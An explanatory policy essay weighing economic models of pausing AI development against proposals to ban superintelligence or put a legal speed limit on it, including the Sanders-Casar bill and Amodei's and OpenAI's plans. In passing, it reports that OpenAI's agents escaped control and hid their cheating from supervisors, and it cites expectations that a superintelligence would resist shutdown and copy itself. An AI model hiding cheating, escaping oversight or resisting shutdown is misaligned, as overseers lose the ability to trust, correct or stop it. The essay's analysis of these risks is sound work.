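Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, has recently stressed the harm of not building it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

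He counts only people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching immediately is better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

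The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so Bostrom's timing model is more relevant to a pause. It in effect applies the break-even rule continuously. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die during a year of waiting. Four-fifths of those would have survived the launch, so a year's wait loses about 2 lives in every hundred. At first, safety work lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, which slightly outweighs that loss. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after eight months it equals the loss from waiting. At the same rate of progress, the optimal delay is zero for a starting risk of 5% and more than nine years for one of 50%.

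Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. He expects the risk to fall fastest just after a system is finished, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then much more slowly. The best pause in that scenario is about four months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should reach the capability quickly and pause before using it widely.

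This lends some support to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, but it is much less favourable to halting the training of today's models. Bostrom lists many ways a government moratorium could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause later, it might push the work into military programmes, or it might never end. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

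These results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If medicine made large advances without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if ageing were about to slow by 90%, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### If delay doesn't reduce the risk

All these arguments for waiting depend on something improving in the meantime. When Bostrom sets the rate of safety progress to zero in his model, a temporary delay is never the best choice. Launching immediately is best for starting risks up to 95%, and never launching is best at 99%.

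In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, explains how delay could even make things worse. He separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. Without any safety research, this increases the danger from operating models and leaves the danger from the steps unchanged.

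Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if companies go at full speed through the 18 months between automating software engineering and outperforming top human experts. He then imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6% per company and to finish no more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. (*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a pause between rivals, also gives a leader that pauses alone about 12 months before the follower passes it.)

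Keeping the first promise would require safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. Even with every chip assigned to safety, that would take at least 17 months under Gan's central assumption about how productive the research is. The regulator has 30 months, but developers need some of the computing power to build the model. If the research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

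If it is about 70% as productive, one plan does work. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original path a year late while using its growing stock of chips to continue the safety work. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

Gan says these numbers, which make delay look well worth it, aren't estimates. His central assumption comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The model can therefore show how well safety research would have to perform for delay to work, but not whether it would perform that well, which nobody has measured.

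### If future generations count

Bostrom's results change a good deal when people who aren't yet born count too. Deaths during a delay are still a loss, but humanity goes on, and later generations can enjoy the benefits of AI. The most important factor is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against such background dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, but Bostrom's patient would accept far higher risks.

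Take the earlier example with a starting risk of 20%, and suppose for illustration that other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year until a successful launch removes them. If survival of the species is all that counts, this 0.1% replaces the 2.5% of people who die each year. The best delay grows from eight months to about 29 years. (That assumes safety research keeps removing a tenth of the risk every year for three decades, which is optimistic.)

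Jones again compares using AI with never using it. In that comparison, when AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. But if later generations could have the same long lives after a delay, their interests are a reason to launch AI safely and hardly a reason to hurry.

### Expert estimates of the risk

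Estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. For the main survey he cites, in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median depended on the wording of the question. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median of about 10% from a 2022 survey and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters.

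Some forecasters outside the field are more pessimistic. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, would take over by 2100. Higher estimates come from the AI Futures Project (75%) and Marcus Williams of OpenAI (70%).

These people weren't all answering the same question. The 75% applies only to a period of full-speed development that hasn't begun, and Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Survey respondents who know how to build a model aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on the world, and researchers who worry about the subject may be more willing to answer. The surveys also came well before the incidents of 2026.

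The risk estimates differ enough to reverse the decision. In the earlier illustration, delay had to cut the risk by 1.25 points to be worthwhile. If a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 12.5%, which is true of the higher estimates but not of the survey medians. But if a year's delay meant losing only a tenth of a year of life, the cutoff would be 2.5%, and waiting would be worthwhile at every one of these estimates.

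Disagreement among experts isn't a reason to ignore the risk. Someone who gave estimates of 5% and 75% equal weight would average them to 40%, and a tenth of that is 4 percentage points, well over the threshold. But one extreme estimate can decide the result, and no forecaster has a track record on extinction. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution somewhat. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small.

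### Facts and value judgements

Several of the inputs are factual questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether AI will raise growth to 10% a year and halve the death rate, and how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Better evidence could in principle lead people with different politics to agree on the answers.

How much future people matter is a value judgement, and so is the discount rate as Bostrom uses it, which is how much less a year of life counts because it comes later. People who agree about every fact could therefore disagree about whether to launch. If launching carries a 50% risk that safety work can't reduce, launching at once is best in his model when there is no discounting, and never launching is best when the discount rate is 3% a year.

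Jones's γ is partly an empirical quantity and partly a value judgment. Economists can study how people trade money against danger in their own lives, but a government still has to decide whether those choices should guide a decision that risks everyone's life. The poor benefit more from growth, and the old and sick have less time to wait, so they may reasonably accept risks that a young, comfortable person would refuse. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay, which challenges the assumption that egalitarian values must favour caution.

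Jones also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as just as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and for them the cutoffs in his table are too high.

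## The bill and treaty proposals to ban superintelligence

Several of the economic models compare using advanced AI with never using it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and released its text on September 23. Others have drafted a treaty or called for a ban that could end once scientists agree the technology is safe.

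### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Nobody in the United States could build or deploy superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it outperformed humans in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

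The pause would start immediately and extend to less capable systems, covering any trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic chose for its June proposal. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

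So the pause could end without anyone proving that advanced AI was safe, although the department's rules might demand such proof. The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the department's head. A president who disliked the law could fill the posts quickly and accept weak rules, while one who wanted the pause to continue could leave the posts empty.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The department would supervise removing dangerous abilities and destroying any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

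People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won majorities in the November midterms, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes, but Trump can veto what they pass. Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress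 ends.

### The 2025 statement and the draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement also made strong public support a condition for lifting the prohibition.

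The Sanders-Casar ban, by contrast, would keep superintelligence illegal even if every scientist considered it safe, unless Congress changed the law. The statement has a different weakness, since it did not specify who would decide when the consensus was broad enough.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues worry about extinction, instability between countries and malicious people misusing the technology. Their ban is conditional too, as they want countries to hold back superintelligence until development can go ahead safely.

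In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, drafted it. But it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that these very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them.

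### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban rely on three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control an AI system that is much more capable than people.
2. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it.
3. The companies building these systems won't stop on their own.

If all three are true, governments have a strong reason to forbid superintelligence, at least until someone learns how to control it.

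Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, defends the first premise in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He argues that companies can't control even their present systems, and that later ones will be smarter and harder to understand. The attack on Hugging Face supports his claim about present systems, but it doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

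Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at least implicitly rejects this premise. According to Gizmodo, he thinks the best protection is to distribute superintelligence widely and let every person direct it. But people can only direct a system that obeys them, so his plan can't start until the control problem is solved. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is closer to the campaigners. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang warned in November that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI, though he strongly believes a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course. Amodei also accepts the danger but expects safety work to catch up if progress slows, so he sees no need for a ban.

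The evidence that a loss of control would be permanent is mostly theoretical. Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, expects a superintelligence to resist shutdown and make copies of itself. OpenAI's agents escaped, but people regained control of them. Trump, who calls the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, presumably rejects this premise and the one about control.

Sanders's office noted in September that the major developers had promised to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps". That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. Trump trusts the companies to police one another because a disaster would ruin them, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. They do have that incentive, but it is too weak,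 because a company that stops bears all the losses from stopping, while the harm from a catastrophe falls mostly on other people.

The argument also depends on a ban preventing superintelligence rather than moving it abroad. Mike Johnson disputes this, warning that the United States would lose the race to China. Sobel replies that a superintelligence nobody can control isn't a weapon, and would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He and Sobel disagree about China largely because they disagree about control. Winning the race would benefit a country only if its government could control superintelligence, and in that case it would be dangerous for one country to give it up alone.

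Researchers may eventually solve the control problem, so the case for a permanent ban needs a reason to reject even superintelligence that works perfectly. One possible reason is Kokotajlo's view that even a successful project would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history", because the systems would obey a tiny group of people.

### How governments could enforce a ban

A government would start with the companies that make the chips used for training. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so they could give each chip a serial number and record who bought it. Owners would have to declare the chips they already have, and officials could compare these declarations with past sales.

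Owners would next register every large cluster, meaning a group of chips linked together so that they can train one model. The size threshold depends on how long a training run would take. For example, if one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would need about 290,000 days to complete a run of 10^25 operations. The same run would take 29 days on 10,000 chips, more than nine months on 1,000 chips and about eight years on 100. A register of all clusters with at least 1,000 chips would therefore cover most attempts to finish such a run within nine months, unless developers split the work between unregistered sites.

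Inspectors would then visit the clusters. They could easily count chips and check serial numbers, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Inspectors could look at power use and data traffic, or repeat a sample of the recorded work to check that the results match. Companies would worry about revealing trade secrets, and governments would worry even more about revealing military secrets. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors inside every leading laboratory, where they could also see research that counting chips would not reveal.

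Within one country, courts can punish violations of a ban by imprisoning people and dissolving companies. No court could punish China or the United States that way, so other countries would have to rely on sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. The Sanders-Casar bill would require the American government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but those controls would do little against a country that already had enough chips or could make its own.

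### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release says "exceeds" and "most domains". The 2025 statement is much narrower, covering only AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that writes and programs better than most people might meet the early summary's definition but not the statement's. "Human performance" could also mean that of an average person or that of an expert, which are very different standards.

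*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The press release does claim that models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, which sounds a lot like the ability to deceive humans.

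Supporters can answer that a law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late, so it has to cover the warning signs, and that the department would remove dangerous abilities from existing models without necessarily outlawing the models. This is a good reason to monitor the warning signs but a poor one to threaten people with prison over them, since developers have to know what the law forbids, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague.

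People who have studied the bill disagree about the legal effect of these abilities. Casar described a ban on systems that have them. Stan calls self-modification a warning sign, while Crowell & Moring treat several such abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence. Some campaigners at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier development, avoid the problem by asking for development to stop at the present level of capability. That would be easier to apply but would forbid much more.

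### Cheap training and secret projects

A compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations now would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. A cluster of 100 chips could then train it in three and a half months instead of eight years. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit and registering smaller clusters, until the rules covered many universities and ordinary businesses.

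Superintelligence may need far more than 10^25 operations, which would keep small groups from building it for longer. A ban would also slow improvements in methods if it stopped the large experiments that produce them. Even a ban that lasted only a decade could then be worthwhile if researchers used the time to solve the control problem. This argument supports the treaty or the 2025 statement better than the Sanders-Casar bill, whose permanent ban would have to keep working however much methods improved.

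Secret projects are a more immediate worry. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, but a government could pass one off as an ordinary cloud service or spread the chips over several sites. It would also have more to gain by cheating once its rivals had stopped. But the staff might talk, and the project would have to do without published research from abroad. Inspectors would only need to catch serious violations, as long as they caught them in time. If a rival needs about 12 months to overtake a country that has stopped, as in one of the models described earlier, inspectors would have most of a year.

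None of these measures would work in China without its agreement, and the bill would start the American pause before China had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged the objection but replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for binding rules, but it doesn't explain why the United States should adopt them first.

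Khanna has a better answer. He told NBC that China doesn't want to lose control of its models either, and he called for a verifiable treaty with monitoring of the leading laboratories, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI risks, but a dialogue falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

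### State power and lost benefits

At first, chip registers and inspections would affect a few large companies. If training became cheap, enforcement would reach many more people, and officials might have to forbid certain research as well as certain machines, which would mean deciding what scientists may study and publish. A ban that exempted the military would leave the government as the only legal owner of the technology.

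The bill would give these powers to a cabinet department, whose head the president can normally fire at will. Sanders and Casar plainly don't trust Trump with AI, yet his appointee would decide which companies got a charter if the bill passed during his term. A president could reward friendly companies and threaten hostile ones. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, proposes an independent safety agency, which would reduce this danger if it stayed independent.

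Supporters reply that the alternative is worse, because without a ban a handful of executives might gain more power than any official has. The strength of this reply depends on when superintelligence would arrive. The AI Futures Project estimates one to ten years. If it is that close, new powers for the state may be the smaller threat, but if it is 50 years away, people would live under those powers for decades while facing little danger from AI. The choice also depends on whether someone fears governments or corporations more, which evidence about AI can't settle.

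Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Work on smaller and more specialised systems could continue. But the 10^25 limit would delay the next general-purpose models, including those that medical researchers hoped to use, and a permanent ban would give up any benefits that only superintelligence could provide.

Because the ban is permanent, Jones's comparison between using AI and never using it applies. With γ at 2, the highest extinction risk he found worth accepting was 4.9% if AI only sped up growth and 29% if it also halved the death rate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. By Jones's cutoffs, Hinton's estimate justifies a permanent ban if superintelligence would mainly make people richer, but not if it would also double their lifespans. A conditional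 ban is easier to defend because people could still have the benefits once the risk had fallen.

### Who wants a ban

The signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about most of politics. They include Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Among the populist conservatives are Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed. (Pope Leo XIV has called for safeguards on AI, which is a more modest request.)

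Distrust of large technology companies seems to explain this coalition better than the left-right divide does. Sanders calls the people who run these companies "oligarchs", and Axios noted that he and Bannon had also both opposed data centres. Earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law that also protected workers and privacy. People with those concerns have reasons to support a ban on superintelligence that have little to do with extinction. Those reasons don't weaken the argument about control, but they make it worth checking whether these people would accept the same evidence about an industry they liked.

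Some employees of AI companies also back the bill, although it would hurt their employers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. Their support is some evidence in the bill's favor because it goes against their interests, but we can't infer from a few volunteers what most of their colleagues think.

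Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but prefers "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

### How Democrats divide

The ban's best-known supporters in Congress are progressives. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence must be part of Congress's top priority. El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and to require companies to report breaches.

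Khanna co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill and has also planned his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards were in place, and create an agency to enforce them. Employees who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system or disabled its safeguards could face criminal charges. Khanna said Amodei's call for slower progress in September hadn't gone "nearly far enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

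His proposed ban would also be hard to define. Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI, meaning AI that trains itself without people, which he says nobody can build yet. A law that covered only such AI would let companies continue nearly everything they do now, but one that covered AI systems that help to build their successors would stop much of the current work at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code.

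Other Democrats want narrower rules. Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would require developers to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants a federal standards agency to lead model testing. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a seat in the House in November, favours independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them.

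Part of this disagreement is about the danger. A kill switch is useful only if people notice the problem in time and the system can't stop them from using it. Someone who accepts the second premise of the case for a ban would expect the switch to fail when it was most needed, but Lieu's bill makes good sense as protection against accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

Lieu found a Republican partner within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and others have signed on to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require safety audits. A ban is much less likely to pass, but it gives candidates a clear position. Obama has urged Democrats to put AI oversight at the centre of their agenda, and wants the party's 2028 presidential candidates to have a "clear plan". Axios judged that even if Sanders's bill fails, it shows he thinks there is an audience for much more aggressive policy.

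## The AI companies' proposal for a legal speed limit

Dario Amodei accepts part of the case for a ban on superintelligence. He thinks voluntary promises aren't enough, because one careless company could endanger the public. But he wants Congress to slow AI development, not stop it. He called for a slowdown in general terms in September 2026, and in November he outlined a law that would make companies wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

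In September he argued that safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models became critically capable, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under his three-step plan, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them permanently, with access similar to an employee's. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The United States would seek to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

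The debate about pacing began before Amodei's essay, and employees of AI companies joined it with a letter in July. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the biggest question is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of Anthropic, points out that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the gain also came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

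### The five principles

Amodei's November outline has five parts. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative website, nevertheless summarises them in useful detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
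2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve later ones.
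5. **Pacing the frontier.** A regulator would block models above a set level of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. States could add stricter rules, and companies would still have to pay for harm they caused through carelessness.

The first three principles mostly give outsiders information and a way to stop a dangerous model. The other two would directly affect how fast companies could develop AI.

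### How the waiting period would work

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build another. He doesn't think AI can build its own successors without people yet, but he says it may be able to soon and calls letting it do so "dangerous and ill-advised".

Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with the newest model's help, and works half as fast with the previous model. If it must wait 90 days to use the newest model, it gets only 45 days' worth of work done in that time and then needs another 135 days. The next model takes 225 days, a quarter longer than without the wait.

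Now suppose that AI does nearly all the research, and the newest model could build its successor in 30 days. The previous model would need 60 days and would finish before the wait was over, so the rule would double the development time from 30 days to 60. The wait slows development most when AI is speeding it up most. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

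A developer might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. A regulator could prevent this by adding the steps together. The exemption that Amodei expects for safety and security work would be harder to police, because research that makes a model follow instructions better, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful.

### Why Amodei prefers thresholds to a compute cap

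Amodei describes two ways to carry out the fifth principle. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Derek Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about blocking, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A company with better safeguards could move sooner under that approach, whereas a compute cap would give it the same allowance as a careless company.

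He suggests that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could set the thresholds. It could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply than a cap, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. To block training, a regulator would have to rely on forecasts or test the model at intervals while the company trained it. It would also have to decide which safeguards "match" a given capability, and there is no accepted way to measure that. A workable law might use compute to decide which training runs to review and capability tests to decide whether they may continue.

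The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates appeared in the economic models above, would rather limit the risk directly. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that outside assessors could enforce a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The group admits that this would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to do well. A 1% limit is also surprisingly permissive, because a company that ran that risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe over a year.

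### Why he rejects a full pause

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise.

Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how much time his plan can gain. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. To get that much time safely, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants tighter export controls, which might widen the lead, but he says little in November about persuading China.

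In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers this the plan's main weakness. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

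Much of this disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Export controls and a modest delay might be enough if researchers need one more year, but the American lead is too short to give them ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticizes Amodei for not explaining why he thinks companies can build superintelligence safely. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, which would show whether his objection is really about China.

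### What Anthropic says it has done

Anthropic says it is already taking first steps towards these principles. Most of the details come from the company itself.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer. In the example above, where the next model takes 180 days, a 14-day wait would add only a week.

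The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

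Anthropic also says it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay. Smaller research projects have continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News. The company has held back the general release of some new models until it can detect misuse better. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others.

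Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. There is some evidence for the delay, since the company told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. False statements in a share prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so the newsletter accepts that the schedule probably did change.

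The evaluators inside Anthropic, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could in principle confirm the dates and check which jobs used a new model during the 14 days. But Mowshowitz says AI companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by publishing a log that an evaluator had checked.

### The share listing

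Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. The shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, an index provider was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

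Tech Trenches lists several years of warnings by Amodei and his colleagues, and notes that each warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic launches products so often that almost any date would be close to one. The stronger point is that the delay cost Anthropic little money in the short run. It had released new versions of its models on November 9, three weeks before the essay, and the delayed model wouldn't have earned money for months.

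People had already questioned Anthropic's motives in June, when it called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* said that any market leader would like its rivals to stop catching up, but that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't consider Anthropic's statement a genuine call to slow down.

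Both may be partly right. Amodei can believe in the danger and also know that a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers. He openly relies on this appeal, telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

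Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The formula is:

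perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely options. A lower score is better.

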